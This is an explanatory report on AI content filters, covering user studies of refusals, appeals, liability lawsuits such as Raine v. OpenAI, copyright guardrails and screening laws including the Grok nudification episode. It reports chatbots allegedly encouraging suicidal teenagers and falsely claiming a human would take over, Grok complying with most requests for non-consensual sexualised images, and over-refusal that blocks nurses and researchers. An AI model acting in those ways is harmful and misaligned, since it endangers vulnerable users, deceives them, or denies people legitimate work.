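| Full answer | The dose |

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful aim. They reacted worst to direct refusals. Partial answers lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and transparency less than half as much as refusals did. Every rating depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected, and the imagined motive made almost no difference.

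Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers as the best way to combine safety with a good experience. But their partial answers are deliberately vague and never disclose that anything was withheld, which is close to what researchers objected to in Fable 5. The setting probably explains the different reactions. A nurse who needed a dose for a waiting patient would soon notice if the reply left it out, but each participant saw only one reply to an imaginary request, so they had no fuller answer to compare it with and lost nothing if it was incomplete.

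Telling users what a partial answer leaves out might keep most of the benefit without misleading anyone. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. The closest approach in their study was redirection, which made the refusal clear and did worse.

Partial answers are also harder for a filter to provide than for a model, because the main model or a fallback would have to write the reply. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom gave partial answers without being instructed to. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked them last.

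Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react to repeated refusals. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies that were true answers, false answers or refusals. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four. Some refusals explained that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

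| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

An explanation clearly helped at the lower refusal rate. At twice that rate, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Both rates are far higher than most chatbot users would experience, but a biologist using Fable 5 in June would have been blocked more often than either group. A better-worded notice would probably have made little difference to that user.

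Participants also found false answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A company that adjusted its service to maximise satisfaction could therefore favour confident false answers over refusals. Nahar and colleagues advise against relaxing a refusal policy just because users dislike it.

People who disliked a refusal did not usually dislike the system, and overall ratings of its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the five groups. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

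These refusals were about missing knowledge, so people may react differently to a message that implies they are dangerous. Both experiments used answers written in advance, so participants could not rephrase a question or argue, as real users do.

### Does screening make people trust the answers they get?

If a service sometimes withholds an answer, users might assume it has checked the answers it delivers. If so, screening could make them trust those answers too much.

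Nahar and colleagues tested something close to this. Participants rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did, and they did not think the first system was more confident in its answers. Both results held for correct and false answers. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences, so a big increase in trust is unlikely, at least over 18 questions.

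But the participants saw a system that seemed to lack information, and nobody told them that a safety filter had checked the answers. There is little direct evidence on how people respond when they are told. A company that advertises its screening might create more trust than a few refusals do. Users who have never had anything blocked may not know that screening takes place.

Research on news offers a rough analogy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported experiments in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning. Readers may have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

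The effect could be weaker or stronger with chatbots than with news. News readers see marked and unmarked headlines side by side, usually from many publishers, while chatbot users get one answer at a time from a single source and may go months without seeing a block. Nahar and colleagues did show refusals alongside false answers, and found no such effect.

People who drew this conclusion about a chatbot would often be mistaken about what the filter checks. Most of these filters screen for harm and do not test whether an answer is true, so a wrong figure for a safe dose of paracetamol could easily pass. Users also cannot assume that an answer was checked, because some services deliver answers unfiltered when the filter fails.

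### Safety promises and terms of use

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their screening confidently, but neither promises that it will stop every harmful answer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that technical systems "help prevent and detect misuse". Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 calls its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

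OpenAI's terms of use put more of the responsibility for checking output on the user than its safety page does. The terms of December 2024 offered the services "as is" and told users to check output for accuracy and suitability before relying on it. Someone who had read only the safety page could reasonably think that OpenAI had already done more of that checking than it had.

Terms of use also list what users may not do, and a filter can enforce those rules automatically. Anthropic's ban on building competing models applied to every customer before Fable 5 existed. The hidden safeguard would have enforced that ban without telling affected customers that Anthropic suspected a violation or giving them a chance to explain.

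### Appeals

Providers offer more recourse for losing access to a model than for a single blocked message. If OpenAI suspends a customer's access for seven days over cybersecurity concerns, and the customer thinks this was a mistake, they can ask support to restore it sooner. OpenAI also lets businesses attach a separate identifier to each of their users, so that it can suspend one user, after a human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation.

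Both companies mainly let users respond to individual blocks by sending feedback. Anthropic uses reports of wrong blocks to improve its filters, but does not promise to reconsider the request or reply to the user. In Codex, users could report a mistaken switch with a command, or apply to OpenAI's programme for trusted users to regain access.

This difference is partly sensible. A suspension lasts for days and can stop a business from working, while someone with a blocked question can often rephrase it in seconds. A formal appeal would usually take longer than finding the answer elsewhere. But rephrasing doesn't help a toxicologist whose whole subject triggers the filter. They need someone to review the pattern of blocks, and a feedback button doesn't guarantee that review.

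Social-media platforms have handled appeals for longer, but they say little about AI-generated material. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate such content, and neither explained how it would handle these cases. Platforms generally applied the same procedures as for any other post. Those procedures assume that a user made or shared the content, so they are poorly suited to a chatbot that blocks its own answer.

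### What services keep in order to screen

A filter can check a message without storing it, but an appeal or account review needs a record. When OpenAI does not retain a customer's data, the customer gains privacy. However, the extra checks on their individual requests may cause more interruptions, and support staff will have less to examine if they complain.

Businesses face a similar trade-off over identifiers for individual users. Supplying them protects a business's other customers from losing access because of one user, but it also lets OpenAI link each person's requests over time. Customers who join OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity still need separate approval to avoid data retention.

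After a fallback, Anthropic's API keeps a record for about an hour so that it can send later messages straight to the second model. The record contains that model's name and a hash of the conversation so far, but not the text. This period does not limit how long Anthropic may keep the conversation itself for other purposes.

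## Who is liable for what gets through?

A filter's records can become evidence when someone is hurt. By December 2026, bereaved families, state governments and copyright owners had sued AI companies over answers that reached users. Many of these cases depend on what the company's safeguards detected and what the company did next. Courts have decided only a few, so many of the details below are one side's allegations.

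In the United States, people who sue over a harmful answer usually combine three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the person suing has to show | Why the filter matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care, fell short of it and caused harm | A careful company might have screened better |
| Strict product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused harm, however careful the company was | A safer filter may have been feasible, or users may not have known its limits |
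| Consumer protection | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | The filter may not have worked as advertised |

The strength of each claim depends on whether the company had no filter, had one that missed the harm, carried on after its filter flagged the harm, or promised a filter that wasn't running. It may also depend on Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 after a dispute about screening.

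### Why companies once feared moderating

In 1991, a federal judge treated the early online service CompuServe like a bookshop. Because CompuServe did not review what appeared on its forums, it was liable only for material it knew or should have known about. Its rival Prodigy had rules on content and used software to screen posts for offensive language. In 1994, an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy bulletin board, and the brokerage sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, as responsible for its users' posts as a newspaper is for its letters page. A company could therefore reduce its risk by not screening at all.

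Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One part stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Another protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. A platform can therefore delete some posts without becoming liable for those it leaves up.

Whether this covers a chatbot's answers is disputed. The first protection applies only to information from another provider, and the Act treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. A chatbot writes new sentences, so its maker seems to be at least a co-author, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing. AI companies can argue that the model responds to a user's prompt and draws on other people's writing, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract.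 That argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot closely quotes a web page, but much less so when it writes personal advice for someone in distress.

OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. Even social-media companies, whose users write the posts, cannot always rely on that defence. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected Meta's Section 230 argument in litigation over harm to young users. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs blamed the design of the service rather than particular posts. Someone suing over a missing filter could make the same argument, even if a court treated a chatbot's words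 as someone else's.

### When there was no filter

Suppose a company launches a chatbot for teenagers with no check for self-harm. A negligence claim would ask whether a careful company would have added one. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, which judges use as a guide rather than a strict rule. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a check costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by ten percentage points, the company should spend the $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. A fair calculation would add the harm of wrongly stopped answers to *B*. Still, some filters are free or cost little to run, so a company would struggle to defend having no filter on grounds of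 expense.

Under strict product liability, an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, but this rule applies only if the chatbot is a product. That issue arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the company's chatbot lacked adequate safeguards and had drawn him into a harmful relationship.

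In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, but not where it came from the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists the app's default settings and lack of safeguards among the design issues. A missing filter fits that description well because it reflects a decision about how the system works, rather than an idea expressed in its messages.

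In that ruling, the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and they never went to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026), and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

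OpenAI argues in California that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Even if OpenAI wins, it could still face negligence claims. In the social-media litigation, a California judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims against all the companies, as the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. The March 2026 verdict was also for negligence. The classification therefore mainly affects how much the families have to prove, rather than whether they can sue.

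A California law cited in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only that defense, so the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

Consumer-protection law helps least when a company never claimed to screen anything, because the company has not lied about screening. It may still have misled people by calling the product safe.

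### When the filter missed

Every filter misses some harmful content, so a miss alone doesn't prove negligence. The person suing has to show that the company should have known about the weakness and done more about it.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had talked to ChatGPT for months. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that on the night he died he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and that OpenAI's moderation system gave it a self-harm score of 0%. Yet the chatbot's reply, quoted in the complaint, showed that the model had interpreted the picture correctly. If both allegations are right, the moderation system failed to connect the image with the conversation that made the image's meaning clear.

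The Raines argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. The family also cites tests of how GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions. It responded safely every time to single prompts, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. These tests measured the model's own behaviour, not a separate filter's recall. OpenAI published the results after Adam's death, so the family would still have to show what the company knew beforehand.

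Filters may also miss requests that no ordinary category covers. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT helped his 15-year-old son, Mathias, arrange for social media posts to appear after the boy's death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Scheduling a post is harmless in itself, so a filter would have to recognise the reason for the request.

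Under California's product liability law, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test would require a jury to consider false positives. A lower threshold might have caught more of Adam's messages, but it would also have stopped more answers to nurses, novelists and people who wanted to talk about a past crisis. A jury might more easily fault the system for judging each message separately, because reading the whole conversation could reduce both kinds of error.

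OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its terms of use and working around its safety filters. Lawler notes that the terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

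OpenAI's causation argument is serious, because the family has to show that the company's failures were a substantial factor in the death. Its argument about the terms is less persuasive. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use, and self-harm filters are meant to protect people like a distressed teenager who hides his intentions.

The court has made no finding on any of this. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A related wrongful-death case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court, where a judge refused in April to pause it for the state litigation, according to Daily Journal's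 *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Warnings and false answers

OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

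The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings and a message that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, and the journalist soon established that the accusation was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss. The judge rejected his argument that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for any error, however hard the company tried to prevent it.

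That reasoning helps companies that make a real effort to filter but still miss something. But it comes from one state trial court, in a case where the reader didn't believe the answer and nobody was hurt. A notice that ChatGPT may get facts wrong does not warn a teenager or his parents that the chatbot may encourage suicidal thinking.

### When the service flagged something and carried on

The Raines' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's system detected the danger and nobody acted. Edelson PC alleges that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Of the 377, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

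A flag alone does not mean that the service should have withheld its answer. More than half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, and even a correctly flagged message may come from someone who needs a kind reply more than silence. But if the scores were calibrated, as OpenAI intends for its current moderation model, at least 20 of the 23 highest-scoring messages concerned self-harm. Months of rising flags from one 16-year-old are much stronger evidence than any single score, and they could have prompted a human review or a different kind of response.

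A court will also need to establish when the system produced these scores. The Raines say OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time. If so, they bear on what the company knew. Scores produced later by running the saved messages through OpenAI's moderation service would show only what the company could have known.

The family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about suicide because it already stopped requests for copyrighted text. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because one example in the complaint, ChatGPT declining to provide the full text of a book, reads like the model's own refusal and did not necessarily end the conversation. Recognising a request for a named book is also much easier than recognising a crisis. The example still shows that OpenAI was willing to refuse some requests outright.

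Flags matter differently when the person at risk is not the user. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that Doe's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. The claims include negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI was liable.

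In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A company with a record of serious flags would find that argument harder to make than one that never checked, although negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have noticed.

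### Taking on a protective task and doing it badly

American law does not usually require people to rescue strangers, but someone who starts to protect another person must use reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger, if somebody relies on their help and gets hurt as a result, or if they carelessly perform a safety duty that a third party owed.

If a chatbot company offers to alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, the parents may trust the alerts and stop checking their daughter's phone. If the alerts then fail, the family could argue that the offer left her less protected than if the company had offered nothing. That argument is harder to make about a hidden filter that catches 80% of harmful answers, because nobody relied on it and the other 20% would have reached users anyway. The rule therefore gives companies a good reason not to exaggerate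 what their filters do, but little reason to avoid using imperfect ones.

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, used this rule in a claim against Altman personally. Lines survived a suicide attempt in 2025 that he blames on GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that Altman took charge of the safety work before the model's release, then cut months of testing to days over his experts' objections. Lines relies on two of the routes to liability, arguing that Altman increased the risk and took over a duty OpenAI owed its customers. This argument would make an executive who ordered a rushed job liable along with the company, but Lines first has to prove that Altman took charge of the safety work.

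### When the company promised a safeguard and it wasn't there

Consumer-protection claims are strongest when a company advertises a filter and then turns it off. The customer can point to the broken promise instead of having to persuade a jury that every careful company would have had the filter. A negligence claim also becomes easier if the customer relied on the promise. In a product liability claim, the earlier filter shows that a safer design was feasible.

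Lines accuses OpenAI of marketing safety features that it knew routinely failed. Under California's unfair competition law, he can seek a refund and a court order, but not compensation for his injuries. A refund for one customer can be small. Lines paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least May 2024 to June 2025, which comes to about $280 at $20 a month. He seeks damages for the harm itself through his negligence and product claims.

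Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT showed their son a message saying a human would take over the conversation, then continued it itself, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If that is true, the message may have been worse than no message, because a person who thinks help is coming may not look for it elsewhere.

The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a protection. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with instructions to give distressed users space to be heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care. These changes were to instructions for the model's behaviour, not to filter settings, but the legal argument is similar.

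The family says OpenAI made the changes to keep users talking. But the old rule, as the complaint quotes it, covered certain kinds of content and did not clearly prohibit every discussion of suicide. The new instructions still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. There is also a reasonable case against ending a conversation with someone in crisis. The family's argument therefore depends heavily on evidence about why OpenAI made the changes and what its staff expected.

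State governments can bring similar claims on behalf of the public. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also object that some guardrails are easy to get around. The lawsuits concern OpenAI's advertising as well as its technology, so liability could depend both on how well a filter works and on whether OpenAI described it accurately.

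A deployer can break a promise without meaning to. A school might tell parents that "every answer is checked" while using Microsoft's filter, which lets requests through when it is down. During an outage, the promise would be false unless the school's software detected the error and withheld the answer.

### Blocking people's names

A service can keep its chatbot from repeating a false statement about someone by blocking that person's name from its output. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

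ChatGPT had made false and damaging claims about both men. It had described Hood as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose, and he threatened to sue in 2023. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake and restored the name, but it did not explain every name on the list.

A name block makes some legal sense. Once a person has complained, a company that repeats the falsehood can no longer say it didn't know, and blocking the name prevents repetition far more reliably than relying on the model to get the facts right. But the block also stops accurate statements about that person and everyone else who shares the name. A teacher called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to draft a letter signed with his name, and defamation law would have given him no obvious way to object.

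### Filters as evidence in copyright cases

Copyright owners cite a company's existing filters as evidence that it could have blocked more. In American law, a company can be liable for its users' infringement if it has the right and ability to control what they do and profits directly from the infringement. Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. They alleged that Midjourney already blocked violent and sexual images and could block their characters in the same way. Midjourney denies infringement and relies on fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

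This argument brings back the problem from *Prodigy*, because a filter for one kind of content becomes evidence of control over another. It is somewhat persuasive for famous characters, which a classifier can learn to recognise, but much less so for the millions of lesser-known works that Midjourney has no list of. Removing every filter would not be safe either, because a federal appeals court held in the 2001 Napster case that a service must use its power to police infringement as fully as it can.

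Filters can also be evidence that a provider knew about its users' infringement. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In October 2025 the judge allowed claims over users' infringement to proceed, after the publishers argued that Anthropic would not have built guardrails against lyrics unless it knew users were asking for them. The judge found the allegations plausible but did not decide whether they were true.

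The same guardrails had helped to settle another part of the case. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that turned these voluntary filters into an obligation a court can enforce. Anthropic must keep them on its existing models, apply them to new ones, and investigate if the publishers report a failure.

In Germany, an AI company may be liable for copyright infringement even if its filter blocks every infringing output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely for GEMA, in a decision that was open to appeal. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them was itself a form of copying. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in its answers, because simple prompts were enough to produce them.

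### How contracts divide the risk

Businesses that build on someone else's model also worry about copyright claims, and providers offer to cover some of them. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers if a copyright owner sues them over a model's output, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement, provided they keep the required safeguards on. For applications built on Microsoft's platform, the conditions have included a standing instruction to the model not to infringe copyright, testing for infringing output, a jailbreak filter, and checks for protected text and code.

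Under these conditions, changing a filter setting can expose a customer to legal costs. Suppose a marketing firm switches off the check for protected text because it keeps blocking harmless slogans. If the chatbot then reproduces a song lyric in an advertisement, the firm may have to pay for its own lawyers and any damages. Microsoft sometimes accepts a setting that labels matching text without blocking it, so the firm keeps its cover but must deal with the labelled text itself. OpenAI's business terms also deny cover to customers who disable its filtering or safety features.

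This protection mostly covers intellectual property. A bank whose chatbot encourages a customer to harm himself cannot claim under a copyright indemnity. Its contract with the provider often limits what the provider owes and requires the bank to choose suitable filters, test them and supervise its own users.

A company's contract with its software supplier does not determine what an injured customer can claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. Any agreement with a supplier could only have determined whether the airline recovered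 that money.

| Event | Who the customer would probably sue | What the contract may decide |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's filter misses something at its default settings | Both companies | Whether the provider reimburses the deployer |
| The deployer turns the filter off | Mainly the deployer | Whether the deployer loses its indemnity |
| The filter fails and the deployer's software ignores the error | Both, with a stronger case against the deployer | Who had to watch for errors |
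| The deployer advertises checks that the provider never offered | Mainly the deployer | Often nothing, because the promise was the deployer's own |

### Should the law protect good-faith screening?

The argument for protecting companies that screen is that liability could discourage them from doing so, as Congress feared in 1996. A chatbot company probably already counts as the author of its answers, so screening can hardly make it more of a publisher. But each flag it records may later become evidence of what it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to detect less, delete scores quickly or avoid having people read flagged chats.

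Human review brings its own legal risk. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users proposed a class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy while outside contractors read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI may therefore face claims both for failing to read a conversation and for reading too many.

The case against protecting companies from liability is that negligence law already allows for honest effort. As *Walters* suggests, a company that chose a sensible filter, tested it and fixed known faults has a good defence when something gets through. Full immunity would also protect a company that ignored hundreds of correct flags, and would leave the injured family without compensation. Section 230 made more sense for posts by strangers than it does for text written by the company's own product.

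A narrower protection would address most of this concern. The law could provide that having a filter or recording a flag does not by itself prove fault, but still let a jury consider how the company responded to repeated or serious flags. American courts already treat repairs similarly. In federal court, plaintiffs generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. California's version of that rule does not cover strict product liability, so a later improvement to OpenAI's self-harm filter could still count against it in part of the coordinated litigation.

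Even this would leave companies with a reason to block too much, because people are far more likely to sue over harmful answers than over missing ones. Lines has asked the court to order OpenAI to refuse every question about methods of suicide or self-harm, with no workaround. Such an order might protect someone in danger, but depending on its wording, it could also deny an answer to a nurse who asks what dose of paracetamol is lethal, and she would be unlikely to win damages for the refusal.

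## Which laws require screening?

Courts usually consider a missing filter only after someone has been hurt, but some governments require companies to prevent certain content in advance. Most of these laws specify a harm and let the company choose its safeguards, so a service may need a filter in practice even where the law doesn't mention one.

The table compares the main rules in force in December 2026.

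| Rule | In force since | What the service must do | Standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures and security standard | August 2023 (national standard: November 2025) | Check inputs and keep prohibited content out of answers | Numerical pass marks | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws, or suspension |
| EU ban on nudification | 2 December 2026 | Prevent intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
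| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2025 (voluntary) | Reduce severe risks from the most advanced models | Appropriate to the risk | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the underlying law |
| UK Online Safety Act | March 2025 for illegal content | Keep users from illegal content that others share or that a search finds | Proportionate measures | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
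| Australia's eSafety standard and codes | December 2024 and March 2026 | Prevent illegal material, and keep children from harmful material | Depends on the service's risk | Fine of up to A$49.5 million |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | A published protocol | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| India's rules on synthetic media | February 2026 | Stop users from creating unlawful audio, images and video | Reasonable technical measures | Loss of immunity for users' content |

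### China's numerical tests

China's Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They prohibit obscene, violent and discriminatory content, along with calls to subvert state power or undermine national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and sending it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a security standard with tests for these duties. A national version, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to assess services that must register because they could influence public opinion. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

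Each provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also keeps 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. Testers draw samples from these banks.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
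| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a service can answer 15 questions it should refuse, refuse 15 it should answer, and still pass.

None of the other rules in the table sets a numerical limit on wrong refusals. The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything on those subjects. But a model that gives only the government's account of an event has not refused. The limit therefore reduces refusals without ensuring full answers.

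The standard also calls for checking user inputs with keywords, classifiers or similar methods. If a user enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider should act, for example by suspending the service. A novelist who includes the same banned phrase in three consecutive requests could therefore lose access.

### What Grok produced in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate app and through an account on the social network X, where users can give it instructions in public posts. Its picture-editing feature launched in late December 2025, according to *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that users soon used Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children.

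The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised images included those of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images of adults may have been legal.

X first limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This was not screening, because subscribers could still make the same requests. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that in mid-January X announced measures against explicit edits of pictures and applied them to subscribers too.

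The new measures were unreliable. Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could reflect better checks or different requests.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content.

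### The gap in British law

If the Grok account on X posts a picture of someone undressed, the Online Safety Act requires X to take proportionate measures to keep other users from encountering it. That requirement generally doesn't apply when the separate Grok app makes the same picture for one person, because the Act was written for services where people share or search for content.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can't share content with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. If it can generate pornography, the Act requires age checks, but that requirement does not oblige the provider to prevent illegal images of adults. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI's separate app over the creation of such images, but it considered investigating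 whether xAI had adequate age checks.

The same distinction applies to text. When a chatbot answers the nurse's question about paracetamol in a private chat, the Act's duties on illegal content can cover the answer if the chatbot searches several websites first, but not if the answer comes from the model alone.

Other British laws cover part of the gap. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create, or ask someone to create, a sexual image of an adult without their consent. This offence makes the user liable but doesn't require the provider to run a filter. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether the companies had safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data, so it can look at how Grok was built as well as what appeared on X. In February the government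 was still considering how to regulate chatbots.

By mid-October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. It had found that users of some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision.

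### What the EU ban expects of an image service

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on nudification. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then, the Grok images had prompted calls for stronger EU rules.

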